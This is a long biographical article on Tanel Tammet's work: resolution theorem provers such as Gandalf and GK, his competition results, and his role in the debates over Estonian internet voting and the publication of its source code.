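# Tanel Tammet: his career in automated reasoning, Estonia's digital state and artificial intelligence

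## Education, doctoral work on resolution and the Gandalf prover, to 2001

Tanel Tammet (born in Tallinn in 1965) is an Estonian computer scientist and professor of applied artificial intelligence at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech). He works on automated reasoning, particularly theorem provers, which are programs that search for a proof that a conclusion follows from given premises. He became known abroad in the late 1990s for his prover Gandalf, and later built two more, GKC and GK. In Estonia he also helped shape internet voting and IT education, and he often comments on artificial intelligence in the press.

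### From Tartu to Gothenburg

Tammet took his first degree in applied mathematics at Tartu State University. The fullest outline of the years that followed is in the Estonian Academy of Sciences' *Esildis Teaduse Akadeemia liikmekandidaadi esitamiseks tehisaru valdkonnas*, a 2025 text nominating him for membership. According to this text, he took a doctorate at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden under the logician Grigori Mints, then stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher and docent, a rank close to associate professor. The outline needs checking because nominations are written to persuade, but the Gothenburg addresses on Tammet's papers and software through the 1990s are broadly consistent with it.

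Tammet's link to Mints goes back to the Institute of Cybernetics in Tallinn, where both worked. According to *Beginning of Computing in the Soviet Baltic Region*, the institute was created in 1960, mainly thanks to Nikolai Alumäe. Feferman and Lifschitz (2015) write in *In Memoriam* that Mints applied to leave the Soviet Union in 1979 and gave up his post at the Steklov Mathematics Institute in Leningrad so as not to endanger his colleagues. He lived on programming jobs and translations, found part-time work at the Tallinn institute in 1980, and worked there full time from 1985 to 1991. One of his first results there concerned PRIZ, a system that put programs together automatically. Its designers believed their algorithm was complete, meaning that it would find a solution whenever one existed. Mints produced an example it could not handle, and after the repair he and the group's leader, Enn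 Tyugu, proved the new version complete.

Much of Tammet's doctoral work also concerns the completeness of a search. The first entry in his CSAuthors bibliography, *Tanel Tammet*, is a 1988 conference paper on a resolution program "able to decide some solvable classes", four years before the thesis. Mints left for Stanford University in 1991, so much of the supervision presumably took place in Tallinn.

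Tammet received his doctorate from the University of Gothenburg in 1992. The university's repository holds his thesis, *Resolution methods for decision problems and finite-model building*, among its own doctoral theses, and the nomination from the Estonian Academy of Sciences also gives Gothenburg. Wikipedia's *Tanel Tammet* has the same year but names Chalmers University of Technology, the other university in the city. The university's own thesis collection is better evidence than an encyclopedia entry. The confusion probably arose because the two universities shared a department. The title page of Tammet's *Gandalf Reference Manual* (1997) carries a single Department of Computing Science with both universities' names under it, while Tammet (1993), in *Proof search strategies in linear logic*, gave only Chalmers as his address.

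### How resolution works

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, including statements that use "for all" and "there exists". Provers of the kind Tammet builds work on clauses, which are statements of the form "this or that or the other". Each part of a clause is called a literal and is either a simple statement, such as Human(socrates), or the denial of one. "All humans are mortal" becomes the clause "not Human(x), or Mortal(x)", where x can be anything.

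Resolution, which J. A. Robinson published in 1965, is a rule that combines two clauses containing opposite statements into a new clause. The opposites cancel and whatever remains of the two clauses is joined by "or". To prove a conclusion, the prover adds its denial to the premises and looks for a contradiction:

1. not Human(x), or Mortal(x) (all humans are mortal)
2. Human(socrates)
3. not Mortal(socrates) (the denial of what is to be proved)
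4. not Human(socrates) (from 1 and 3, putting socrates for x)
5. the empty clause (from 2 and 4)

A clause is true if at least one of its parts is true. The empty clause has no parts, so it cannot be true, and therefore the three starting clauses cannot all be true. Anyone who accepts the first two has to give up the third. In line 4 the prover found that x had to be Socrates by matching Mortal(x) against Mortal(socrates). It fills in variables only as far as a match requires, so it does not have to try every object in turn.

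If the clauses contradict each other, resolution will find the contradiction given enough time and memory. If they don't, it may run forever. For example, the clauses could be P(a) and "not P(x), or P(f(x))", the second of which means "if P(x) then P(f(x))". Here a could stand for zero, f for "the next number after" and P for "is a whole number". Resolution derives P(f(a)), then P(f(f(a))), and so on without end. Every step is correct and none will produce a contradiction, but the program cannot distinguish this from a case where the contradiction takes many more steps to reach.

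A further restriction allows only the largest statement in each clause to take part in a step. In the second clause, P(f(x)) is larger than P(x) for every x, so "not P(x)" cannot be used. That leaves P(a) and P(f(x)). Neither is a denial, so there is no pair of opposites and no step is possible. The search ends immediately, which shows that the two clauses are consistent. The restriction does no harm in the Socrates example, because Human(x) and Mortal(x) are equal in size and both stay available.

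A restriction on the search must be complete, meaning that it never prevents the search from finding a contradiction that exists. Otherwise, the search could stop without finding one, and stopping would not show that there was none. Completeness has to be proved for each way of ordering statements by size.

### Deciding whole classes of formulas

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it can be true. A program can do this for some sets of formulas, which logicians call decidable classes. Tammet's thesis work went into a monograph on these classes, *Resolution Methods for the Decision Problem* (Fermüller, Leitsch and colleagues, 1993). Tammet, in Tallinn, wrote it with Christian Fermüller and Alexander Leitsch in Vienna and Nail Zamov in Kazan. Much of the older literature had proved decidability by reasoning about the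 models of formulas. The four instead worked with the proof search itself, and took their main method from a 1973 thesis by W. H. Joyner.

This method generalizes the P(a) example. A researcher chooses a class of clause sets, finds a complete restriction of resolution, and proves that it can produce only finitely many new clauses from any set in the class. One way is to show that the nesting of functions and the length of clauses stay within fixed limits, because a finite vocabulary then allows only finitely many different clauses. The search must therefore end, and its answer is correct whether or not it finds a contradiction.

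Tammet wrote two of the eight chapters. The first, chapter 4, is about completeness. It compares orderings that the prover checks before it fills in the variables with orderings that it checks afterwards, and gives general conditions under which a restriction does not make the prover miss a contradiction. It also examines how far such restrictions are compatible with subsumption, the deletion of clauses that a stronger clause makes superfluous. (For example, Mortal(x) makes "Mortal(socrates) or Greek(socrates)" superfluous.) According to Fermüller and colleagues, all the ordering restrictions remain complete when old clauses are deleted in favour of a new one, but some do not when a new clause is deleted in favour of an old one. This matters in practice because a prover that cannot delete clauses soon has too many to process. Zamov's chapter, which gives a decision procedure for a very broad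 class known as Maslov's class K, takes its completeness proof from Tammet's.

In chapter 4, Tammet gave an ordering under which the search always stops on a class called E+, but he could prove it complete only for part of the class. E+ includes all clause sets with function symbols and at most one variable per clause, such as the P(a) example. In the next chapter, Fermüller covered the whole class with a different ordering and an added technique called saturation. The monograph presents this as the first full proof that E+ is decidable.

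Tammet's other chapter, the seventh, deals with models, which the recipe leaves out. A model is an example of a situation in which all the clauses are true. When a search stops without a contradiction, the user learns that the clauses can all be true together but doesn't get a model. A finite model can be checked by hand. For P(a) and "if P(x) then P(f(x))", a single object a is enough, with f(a) equal to a and P true of a. The endless sequence of terms a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on then refers to that one object. If one adds "not P(b)", two objects are enough, with f mapping each to itself and P true of a and false of b.

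Tammet's method does this folding systematically for the combination of two known decidable classes, the initially extended Ackermann class and the essentially monadic class. It first rewrites the clauses so that only literals of a simple type remain. It then takes the variable-free terms that the vocabulary can form, usually infinitely many, and works out equations between them until a finite number of objects is left and every function has a value on each. Finally, it settles which properties hold of which objects. Fermüller and colleagues judge this much more efficient than the obvious method of trying all possible models with one object, then all with two, and so on. On small formulas, Tammet's models were also often considerably smaller than those from the older method of Burton Dreben and Warren Goldfarb. He did not improve the known upper bounds on how large a model may have to be.

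The monograph's last chapter reports experiments on how useful these procedures were for proving theorems in practice. On formulas from Church's logic textbook, the ordering-based procedures were much faster than other provers, some of which failed on a few of the problems. A different procedure, one of Leitsch's, did far better than a standard prover on two test problems, but none of the methods in the book succeeded on a third. These were the developers' own tests on a handful of examples, but they led to a proposal relevant to Gandalf, that a prover should first examine its input and, if the clauses fall into a known decidable class, use the procedure made for that class.

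By 2001 the subject had grown enough for a chapter in the two-volume *Handbook of Automated Reasoning*. *Resolution decision procedures* (Fermüller, Hustadt and colleagues, 2001) runs to 59 pages and lists Tammet last of its four authors. Unlike the monograph, it doesn't identify who wrote which part, so his share in it is unknown. Ullrich Hustadt, the newcomer among the four, had recently written a dissertation on the same subject, *Resolution-Based Decision Procedures for Subclasses of First-Order Logic* (1999). It showed that suitable orderings decide E+, class K and a related class, DK, and used them for logics of knowledge representation, in which people describe concepts and categories for a computer.

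### Provers for other logics

Between his thesis and Gandalf's first competition, Tammet wrote provers for logics with stricter rules than classical logic. In linear logic, for example, a proof can use a premise only once. In February 1993 he announced his paper on linear logic to a mailing list, along with provers that searched both from the goal back to the axioms and from the axioms to the goal. Many readers could not print the file, so he sent a second message and, "to compensate for the mess", put one of the provers online for anyone to download.

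The prover for intuitionistic logic had more influence on what came later. In intuitionistic logic, proving that something exists requires a way to find it, and "A or not A" is not assumed. The method used in the Socrates proof fails here because refuting "not A" does not establish A. Tammet therefore built on a scheme by Sergei Maslov and his own teacher Mints, in which the program starts from simple axioms relevant to the goal and combines them until it derives the goal. He proved several search strategies complete for this scheme and identified a new class of intuitionistic formulas on which the search always ends. He compared his prover with an existing one, using that prover's test problems and theorems from constructive geometry.

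Tammet's *A resolution theorem prover for intuitionistic logic* is from 1996, although the TalTech library catalogues it under the Conference on Automated Deduction (CADE) held in Australia in July 1997. The link in the library's entry leads to the 1996 proceedings. The *Tanel Tammet* bibliography also lists the paper under the 1996 conference, and the reference list in Tammet's manual has it in the 1996 volume, at the same page numbers as the library's entry.

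### Gandalf

Tammet had worked on Gandalf since 1994. The name covers a family of provers, but usually refers to the one for classical first-order logic with equality, which shares much of its code with the intuitionistic version. He wrote it in the programming language Scheme and compiled it to C with his own compiler, Hobbit; without that step it ran about 50 times slower. He named it after Tolkien's wizard because hackers might call its work "automagical", and the name also alluded to ALF, a family of proof systems at Chalmers.

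Gandalf's core is a loop that Tammet took over from Otter, a widely used American prover. The program keeps one list of clauses ready for use and another of clauses waiting. It picks a waiting clause, moves it to the first list, combines it with everything there, and puts the new clauses that survive its tests on the waiting list. It picks the lightest waiting clause five times in a row, then the one that has waited longest, and repeats the cycle. Short clauses are usually more promising because they are closer to the empty clause, but a proof may require a heavy one, and the sixth pick ensures that heavy clauses are eventually used too.

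Users could also have Gandalf start with the denied conclusion on the waiting list and the general premises on the other list. Each step then has to involve the denied conclusion or something derived from it, so the program spends no time combining the premises with each other. In the Socrates proof, it would start from "not Mortal(socrates)" and finish in two steps.

Gandalf differed from other provers in the layer above the loop, which scheduled search strategies. No single strategy is best for all problems, and one that has made no progress after a minute will often have made none after an hour. In its automatic mode Gandalf first analyses the clauses, then lists strategies that look suitable and runs them in turn, each for a share of the available time. It gives short runs to specialised strategies that might miss a proof and longer runs to general ones that will not, and the last on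 the list is typically a general one. The user has to give an accurate time limit (the default is 180 seconds) because the plan depends on it. This approach resembles the monograph's proposal to examine the input first, although Tammet had not carried all of his research over directly into Gandalf. In October 1997 he still listed strategies drawn from his research on orderings among the future improvements.

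Between runs, Gandalf discards nearly everything it has derived. It keeps only clauses that consist of a single literal, which it uses to shorten other clauses, and according to Tammet even this had rarely been useful. He returned to the problem in a 2024 paper on sharing clauses between runs.

In a short journal article, *Gandalf*, Tammet (1997) names a different feature as the program's main strength, its subsumption algorithm for clauses of more than one literal. Checking whether one long clause makes another redundant can be slow because there may be many ways to match their parts, and a prover has to do it repeatedly. Gandalf runs the quick tests first. It compares the length, size, depth and number of variables of the two clauses, then which properties and relations occur in them, and then whether each literal has a possible match. Only pairs that pass these tests get the full comparison,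 which starts with the largest and most specific literals because they are the most likely to fail early.

Gandalf did best on problems with large numbers of long clauses. Tammet expected Otter and the German prover Waldmeister to do better on simpler types of clause and on pure equations. He had tested the program carefully for correctness but gave "no guarantees whatsoever", and he described a known bug that could cause one combination of rules to miss proofs.

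### The competition record

Before the 1990s developers mostly tested provers on problems of their own choosing, so nobody could compare the results. TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers) gave them a shared library of problems, and since 1996 provers have competed annually at CASC, running on the same problems under time limits. Gandalf entered the mixed division in the first year and lost to both Otter and a German prover, SPASS. In 1997 it won the division with 56 of 72 problems, ahead of SPASS with 51 and Otter with 50. Tammet reports that the main change between the two competitions was the new automatic mode. This suggests that strategy scheduling caused the improvement, though he does not give results for the old version on the 1997 problems. In the division for pure equations Gandalf came third, solving 47 of 50 problems to Waldmeister's 49.

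The Estonian Academy of Sciences' nomination text calls Gandalf a six-time winner of the competition, and Wikipedia counts six category wins between 1997 and 2003. The official list of winners, TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition*, bears out the number up to 2003 and adds a seventh win in 2004:

| Year | Division | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Mixed | Gandalf |
| 1998 | Mixed | Gandalf c-1.1 |
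| 2000 | Satisfiable | GandalfSat 1.0 |
| 2001 | Satisfiable | GandalfSat 1.0 |
| 2002 | Satisfiable | Gandalf c-2.5-SAT |
| 2003 | Satisfiable (assurance class) | Gandalf c-2.6-SAT |
| 2004 | Satisfiable (assurance class) | Gandalf c-2.6-SAT |

Gandalf won six CASC division titles, so "six-time winner" is correct, but the phrase is misleading if it is taken to mean that Gandalf was the best prover overall six times, because CASC has no overall title. In both 1997 and 1998, SPASS won two of the four divisions, Waldmeister won one, and Gandalf won the mixed division. The mixed division was a central one, and winning it two years in a row put Gandalf among the leading provers of the day. Vampire, a newcomer, won it in 1999, and Gandalf never won it again.

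Gandalf's later wins were in the satisfiable division, where the clauses contain no contradiction and the prover has to establish this, the problem Tammet worked on in his thesis. From 2003 the division had two classes. In the assurance class a prover only had to report that the clauses were consistent. In the other it had to produce a model, and a program called Paradox won that class in both 2003 and 2004. Gandalf won in 2001 and 2004 with the same version as the year before, so those wins are evidence only that no rival had overtaken it.

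A win also depends on which problems are drawn. According to TPTP, the ranking is based on the number of problems solved and the average time taken, over a limited set of eligible problems. In 1997 the winner solved five more of the 72 problems than the runner-up. Winning also does not prove that a prover is free of errors. Version c-2.6-SAT, which won in 2003 and 2004, dropped out before the 2005 competition because tests on problems newly added to the library had shown that it was unsound, meaning it could give a wrong answer. Those two wins are the weakest of the seven, although the results may well be right, since the fault appeared on the new problems and not on those it had won with.

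## Return to Estonia, the IT College and internet voting, 2001 to 2018

Tammet returned to Tallinn as a professor around the turn of the century, but the exact year is uncertain. His nominators, in the Estonian Academy of Sciences text, list him as a professor at TalTech from 2001. The national research register, in ERIS's *Automaatse teoreemitõestamise meetodid formaalsete spetsifikatsioonide verfitseerimiseks*, lists him as professor and head of a project there that ran from January 1999 to December 2002. The project used theorem proving to check formal specifications, which are exact descriptions of what a program should do. The register gives one title for all four years, so he could have become a professor in any of them. Drechsler and Madise (2002), in *E-voting in Estonia*, still place him in Gothenburg in the autumn of 2001, but they refer readers to his Chalmers home page and may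 have taken the city from there. The only year stated outright is 2001, and the other sources don't rule it out.

The nominators also name him as one of the founders of the Information Technology College in Tallinn and as the creator of its curriculum. They trace his interest in teaching to 1991, when he drew up a plan for informatics education with the professors J. Penjam and V. Tõugu. "V. Tõugu" is presumably a mistake for Enn Tyugu of the PRIZ project, whose surname is spelled Tõugu in Estonian. At TalTech, Tammet headed the chair of network software and led its degree programme, and he wrote or co-wrote two textbooks, one on logic and one on computer networks. All this comes from the nomination, and "creator of its curriculum" may well describe work that several people shared. He also co-founded the Estonian Greens, a political party.

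### Two reports on internet voting

His best-documented public work of these years concerns internet voting. In Estonia this has always meant voting from any computer over the open internet, not on machines in polling stations. Justice minister Märt Rask announced the plan at the beginning of 2001. By the end of February, he and the chairman of Tallinn's city council had agreed to offer internet voting in the city's 2002 local elections, according to The Baltic Times' *First e-elections to be held in 2002* (2001). Two weeks after that story, the same paper's *E-voting idea runs into difficulties* (2001) reported a warning from data security specialist Jaanus Kase that the risk of irregularities was still too serious.

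On 1 March 2001 the Ministry of Justice ordered an analysis of possible methods of internet voting and their risks from Helger Lipmaa, a cryptologist in Helsinki, and his student Oleg Mürk. They called the idea "utopian given current technological capabilities", as the historian Aro Velmet reports in *Free to Choose* (2025). Their main concerns were that nobody could secure the voters' own computers or prevent an attacker from altering votes after the system had recorded them. They advised the government to run pilot projects first and to hold no real internet vote before 2007.

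Neither 2001 report opposed internet voting in principle. Märt Põder, an activist and election observer, summarises both in *What's (still) wrong with Estonian e-voting?* (2023). By his account, Lipmaa and Mürk thought internet voting inevitable within 20 years and laid out a six-year plan for introducing it. They wanted each voter to be able to check that the system had recorded the right vote, and outsiders to be able to check the count.

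In the autumn the Ministry of Transport and Communications ordered a second analysis, to focus on technical questions and costs. Tammet and Hannu Krosing wrote it for the firm IT Meedia and finished it in October, according to Madise's *Milleks on Eestis vaja e-hääletamist?* (2004). The analysis contained recommendations for the voting procedure and a provisional budget.

Accounts differ on how soon Tammet and Krosing thought a vote could take place. Heiberg, Laud and Willemson write in *The Application of I-voting for Estonian Parliamentary Elections of 2011* that the two considered a statewide internet vote possible in 2002. Põder remembers their report as a little more cautious, with a first version "in couple of years" as part of a long-term plan. Neither source is neutral, since Heiberg and his colleagues work for Cybernetica, the company that develops the voting system, and Põder has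 campaigned against its weaknesses for years. But they agree that Tammet and Krosing were much more optimistic than Lipmaa and Mürk. This may be partly because one ministry asked what could go wrong, while the other mostly wanted to know how to hold such a vote and what it would cost.

The optimism came with conditions. Tammet and Krosing, according to Põder, wanted the state to use only open-source software, to have several independent authorities collect the votes, and at first to restrict voting from unsupervised places such as homes. They were probably worried about programs that outsiders cannot inspect, a single office that could drop or change votes, and relatives or employers looking over voters' shoulders. The last condition went directly against the wishes of the minister, Rask, who had said in February that people would benefit only if they could vote at home or at work.

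### What Estonia adopted

Parliament wrote internet voting into the election laws in 2002 and allowed it from 2005, two years earlier than Lipmaa and Mürk had advised. After a trial in Tallinn in January 2005, the first binding vote took place in the local elections that October. Only 9,317 people voted online, 1.9% of those who took part.

The system imitates postal voting with two envelopes:

1. The voter's program encrypts the choice with the election's public key, which anyone can use to lock a vote but not to open one. This is the inner envelope.
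2. The voter signs the encrypted vote with the chip on the national ID card. The signature is the outer envelope, and it shows who has voted.
3. A server checks the signature and stores the vote.
4. When voting is over, officials remove the signatures and carry the encrypted votes on a disc to a computer that is never online. There they open the votes and count them.

By 2011, four of the seven members of the National Electoral Committee had to be present to activate the key that opens the votes. A voter can vote online repeatedly, and only the last vote counts. A paper ballot during the advance voting period cancels any online vote. Lawmakers let voters replace their online votes to counter coercion at home. Madise, a ministry official when the law was drafted, explains that they saw secrecy as a way to protect free choice, and reasoned that a voter who can later replace a forced vote still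 has that protection.

Põder traces the double envelope to Tammet and Krosing's report. If he is right, this was Tammet's main contribution to the system, although postal voting already used two envelopes and others could easily have had the same idea. The state ignored most of Tammet and Krosing's precautions. It let people vote from home from the start, put a single organisation in charge of collecting the votes, and kept the code closed.

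The nominators credit Tammet with a part in creating the electronic voting system. The 2001 report supports this only for his early advice. The system's chief engineer was Tarvi Martens, a former engineer at the Institute of Cybernetics who had also led the technical work on the ID card.

### Lipmaa's alternative

The designers knew that the scheme compromised on security. A 2003 security analysis identified its weak point as "the need to trust central servers and computers of the voters" and judged the compromise reasonable. Lipmaa was less willing to accept it. That August he gave a talk to a seminar on the project, and his slides, *E-valimiste turvalisus* (2003), go through the system part by part.

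Tammet argued that the network is the strongest link, though it looks like the weakest, because encryption stops most attacks on it. The exception is an attack that floods the servers so that votes cannot get through. He considered home computers the hardest problem, because a virus or malicious program can change a vote before the computer encrypts it, and most people don't know how to keep a computer secure. He proposed giving voters a CD from which they could start a minimal version of Linux containing only the voting software. He acknowledged that someone would have to distribute the discs safely across the country, and that he had not yet seen the ID card work with Linux.

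The central servers also worried Lipmaa, because whoever controlled them could find out how people voted, or change the votes. He wanted several servers, each run by a different organisation, such as a political party, a university or the Academy of Sciences. Tammet and Krosing had asked for something similar two years earlier, and Lipmaa added the mathematics to make it work.

One of his two methods uses a form of encryption in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

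E(a) × E(b) = E(a + b)

Suppose a voter's program sends an encrypted 1 for each candidate the voter supports and an encrypted 0 for each of the others. The servers multiply the encrypted values they receive for each candidate and decrypt only the product, which gives that candidate's total. They never need to decrypt an individual vote. Decryption requires at least half of the servers to cooperate, so a corrupt organisation cannot decrypt votes on its own.

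In his other method, each server in turn shuffles the encrypted votes, disguises them, and publishes a proof that it has not changed any votes. Anyone can check the proof without learning the order of the shuffle.

Both methods fail if most of the servers are corrupt. Lipmaa left open whether Estonia had enough independent organisations to run them and whether politicians would accept the idea. These were fair questions in a country of 1.4 million people, where many computing experts had worked at the same institute.

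### The campaign for the source code

Tammet kept pressing for openness, which meant making the source code, the text of a program as programmers write it, public. In a paper election, observers can watch people cast ballots and officials count them. In an internet election a program does this work, and watching a server reveals very little. If the code is public, outsiders can at least check it for errors that lose votes or weaknesses that an attacker could use. ERR News' *E-Voting Source Code Made Public* reported that before 2013 people in Estonia could read the code only if they signed a confidentiality contract. Such a contract makes it awkward for them to reassure or warn the public about what they find.

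The Electronic Voting Committee, which Martens headed, released the server software's code on 11 July 2013. Heiki Ojasild, an advocate of internet freedom, credited the authorities in ERR News' *Release of E-Election Software Code 'Did Not Go Far Enough'* with "finally listening to professor Tanel Tammet". Tammet was evidently a leading voice, but Martens attributed the decision to discussions with numerous Estonian IT experts.

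The release could not prove that the servers ran the published code. A reader raised this within a day in the comments on Slashdot's *E-Voting Source Code Made Public In Estonia* (2013). The National Electoral Committee's page for the release, *e-hääletamise tarkvara* (2013), states that the two are the same, but voters have to take this on trust or rely on the auditors who watch the installation. Correct server code also cannot repair a vote that a virus changed on the voter's computer, or reveal whether an insider has tampered with stored votes. Heiberg and his colleagues write that, without strict procedures, whoever runs the system could add or remove votes on a large scale without getting caught.

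The release had two limits. First, the licence allowed people to read the code and suggest corrections, but not to publish their own versions. A programmer at Skype compared calling this "open-sourcing" to North Korea holding elections. Tammet, who had wanted the release, sided with the officials and saw "no reason at all" to let people make their own variations. Martens agreed in ERR News' *Architect*, insisting on central control of development. Their position was reasonable for the narrow purpose of checking the I-voting system's code, since a reader can find a fault and report it without publishing a rival version.

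The program that runs on the voter's computer also stayed closed, and this is harder to defend. Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for software that anyone may study and change, asked the authorities that July to release everything as free software. In FSFE's *Electronic Voting Committee's response to our Open Letter on Freedom and Internet* (2013), Martens answered that publishing the voter's program would make it "unacceptably easy" to create a fake one, and that the committee could control its own servers but not people's computers.

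This kind of secrecy does slow attackers down. Cybernetica's developers had deliberately made the program hard to take apart, and they hoped that a seven-day voting period would be too short for anyone to build and spread an attack. But in 2011 a student, Paavo Pihelgas, wrote software that could interfere with votes, and in 2015 Põder worked out enough of the closed program to cast an invalid ballot, which the program was not supposed to allow. The secrecy also kept honest reviewers from reading the code for the part of the system that Lipmaa considered most exposed.

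### Critics and officials

Pihelgas's program could stop a vote from reaching the server without the voter noticing. He asked the Supreme Court to annul the online results of the 2011 parliamentary election, in which 24.3% of voters had voted online. The court refused because he had not shown that anyone had manipulated votes. Martens was also unimpressed, saying in ERR News' *E-Voting Architect Stands by His Creation* that a system can only be proven insecure, never secure, and that his team's approach had been to put the system into use and see whether problems arose.

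This reply is reasonable for most software but less so for elections, where a successful attack may leave no trace. After visiting Tallinn that year, the American computer scientist Barbara Simons wrote in Verified Voting's *Report on the Estonian Internet Voting System* that nobody could prove whether the election was rigged, because an internet election allows no recount.

In 2013 officials added a check that let voters use a phone, for up to 30 minutes after voting, to see whether the server had received the right choice. If enough people use it, this makes it much harder for a virus to change many votes unnoticed. The check doesn't show that the vote remains stored until the count, which may be a week later.

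The harshest criticism came from Springall and colleagues (2014), outside researchers who observed the October 2013 local elections and rebuilt the system in a laboratory. Their paper, *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System*, concluded that attackers could change the outcome of an election without detection and recommended that Estonia stop using the system at once. Election officials replied that complete security was impossible, that voters bore some responsibility for their own computers, and that the digital signature made online voting about as secure as paper. Velmet notes that the Centre Party, a long-standing opponent of internet voting, had invited the researchers. The invitation helps explain why the report met with such hostility in Estonia, but it doesn't affect whether the attacks would work.

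The officials' best argument was about their procedures. In his letter to the Free Software Foundation Europe, Martens pointed to auditors, trained observers, cameras and sealed bags for the storage media, and maintained that no organiser could make an unfair change without the others knowing. Lipmaa's objection still applies, because voters have to rely on people watching each other instead of a proof they can check. In May 2014, prompted by the new criticism, Lipmaa published *A Simple Cast-as-Intended E-Voting Protocol by Using Secure Smart Cards*. The protocol was an alternative to the phone check, and he had proposed it privately two years earlier.

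A 2017 redesign added much of what he had described in 2003, including the special encryption, the shuffling and the proofs. Põder, who had pressed for the change, was only partly satisfied. He said that officials still skipped the shuffling in the first count in 2019 to get quick results, and that voters could not follow a vote from their own check to the final tally.

Tammet does not seem to have regarded the system as finished. In 2003 he wrote a short article called *E-voting and pragmatic choices*, and in 2023 he published one in the newspaper *Postimees*, *E-valimiste karikakramäng vajab täiustamist*, whose title says that e-elections need improvement. The law now requires the code to be published "before the elections", and in a case that Põder brought over the 2025 local elections, the Supreme Court of Estonia had to decide only how early that meant.

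### X-tee, Tiger Leap and applied research

The nominators describe Tammet as an important initiator of and participant in X-tee and Tiger Leap, two other major parts of the Estonian digital state. X-tee, known in English as X-Road, lets separate databases exchange data, so one office can look up what another already holds. Tiger Leap began putting computers into Estonian schools in 1997. His role in both remains the nominators' claim, and they do not say what he did. The Tiger Leap claim calls for some caution because his 1997 Gandalf manual still gives a Gothenburg address, though he could have advised from abroad or joined later.

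In Tallinn he did applied research outside theorem proving. The nominators mention work on how the state could make better use of its data, and on automatic recommendation systems, including one for museums. The best known of these systems, Sightsmap, uses data to find places popular with tourists and shows them on a map.

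## Reasoning with uncertain facts and exceptions, 2019 to 2026

Gandalf worked from premises assumed to be true, such as the axioms of a mathematical theory. Since 2019 Tammet has been adapting the same kind of prover to everyday knowledge, where facts are uncertain, sources disagree and most rules have exceptions.

An ordinary prover handles such material badly because it proves a statement by assuming the statement is false and looking for a contradiction. If the premises already contradict each other, it can find that contradiction instead, and so "prove" anything. For example, it can derive that the moon is made of cheese from "birds fly", "penguins are birds", "penguins don't fly" and "Pingu is a penguin".

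In *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020), Tammet expected any sizeable collection of everyday knowledge to contain contradictions. The logical version of OpenCyc, part of a project that had been recording common sense since the 1980s, already contained some. Other collections were free of them only because they left out obvious statements such as "a cat is not a dog". His remedy was a filter that discards every contradiction derived without using the question, and the rest of the prover could stay much the same.

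He wanted to combine the prover with machine learning, which would turn text into logic and suggest answers. The prover would check these answers, add its own and supply the reasoning behind them. Part of his argument was that language models reasoned poorly. He cited tests in which none of five models could work out how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join. Current models answer such questions easily, so that part of the argument no longer holds.

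### GKC and confidences

The later systems all build on GKC, which Tammet presented in 2019 as a resolution prover for very large sets of premises. It can save a lot of time by keeping a knowledge base in shared memory instead of preparing the same material again for every question. On four test problems with about half a million formulas each, a full run took at least four and a half seconds, but on three of them the search itself took less than a tenth of a second.

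By 2021 Tammet, Dirk Draheim and Priit Järv had extended GKC into Confer, which attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each clause. Confer multiplies the confidences of the premises at each step. If "Tweety is a bird" has 0.8 and "birds fly" has 0.9, "Tweety flies" gets 0.72. When two independent proofs reach the same conclusion, Confer combines their confidences c and d into a higher one, c + d − cd, so 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.8. It also looks for proofs of the opposite conclusion and subtracts their confidence.

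Confidences make it harder to delete redundant clauses. A general clause normally replaces a more specific one, but it shouldn't if its confidence is lower. Confer therefore keeps more clauses, which can slow it down. One logic problem took about 0.1 seconds when all the premises were certain and up to 23 seconds when some were not, though most of the other test problems took barely any longer.

### Rules with exceptions

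A confidence of 0.9 for "birds fly" applies to penguins as much as to sparrows, so numbers alone are a clumsy way to express exceptions. In 2022 the same three developers added default rules, which Raymond Reiter had introduced into logic in 1980, and called the new system GK. It stores a default as an ordinary clause with an extra part, a marker for the exception:

not bird(x), or flies(x), or block(not flies(x))

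Suppose that Tweety is a bird, Pingu is a penguin, penguins are birds that don't fly, and the question is what flies. GK then proceeds as follows:

1. It searches for proofs without worrying about exceptions, and finds one for Tweety and one for Pingu. Each proof carries the marker along, with the bird's name now in place of x.
2. For each candidate it starts a new search for the exception. It finds a proof that Pingu doesn't fly, so it rejects Pingu. It finds no such proof for Tweety and accepts the answer.
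3. If the proof of an exception itself relies on a default, GK checks that default in the same way, with less time at each level.

GK needs the time limits because its search for exceptions might never end. To apply a default, a program has to establish that no proof of the exception exists, which is undecidable in general in first-order logic. If time runs out before GK finds a proof, it treats the exception as absent, so it may accept a conclusion that a longer search would have overturned.

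Default rules can also conflict. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, the rules give opposite conclusions about Richard Nixon, who was both. When the two rules have equal priority, GK accepts neither conclusion. Users can rank the rules themselves or let GK give priority to the one about the more specific class, so that a rule about birds overrides a rule about physical objects.

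Most other systems for default rules rely on grounding. Before they start reasoning, they replace the variables in every rule with every named object, which leaves a finite problem they can solve completely. This becomes slow when there are many objects, and impossible when a rule such as "the father of a bird is a bird" creates endless new objects. GK works on the rules as written and fills in variables only as a proof requires.

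Tammet (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search*, timed GK against other systems on the question of whether a particular bird flies. Most of the inputs contained large numbers of irrelevant objects. The times are in seconds, on one machine:

| Input | GK | clingo | I-DLV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic problem | 0.10 | 0.006 | not recorded |
| 1,000 extra objects | 0.40 | 10.34 | under 0.01 |
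| 2,000 extra objects | 0.39 | 99.95 | under 0.01 |
| 100,000 extra objects | 5.83 | stopped after 30 | 0.24 |
| Endless objects | 2.1 | stopped after 120 | not run |

Clingo grounds everything first and soon falls behind. I-DLV first identifies the rules relevant to the question, and it easily beat GK on all the large finite inputs. GK's clearest advantage was on problems with infinitely many objects, where clingo, DLV and s(CASP) all failed.

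GK also needs a knowledge base. *Knowledge Integration for Commonsense Reasoning with Default Logic* (Järv, Tammet and colleagues, 2022) described how to build one automatically, using default logic to represent uncertain and contradictory statements. GK's project page, *A commonsense reasoner*, offers rules converted from eight existing collections.

### From English to logic

The next step was to let people ask questions in English. *An experimental pipeline for automated reasoning in natural language (short paper)* (Tammet, Järv and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this in four stages. Stanza, a parser from Stanford, works out the grammar of each sentence. A second program turns the result into logic, GK searches for an answer, and a final program turns the answer and its proof back into English.

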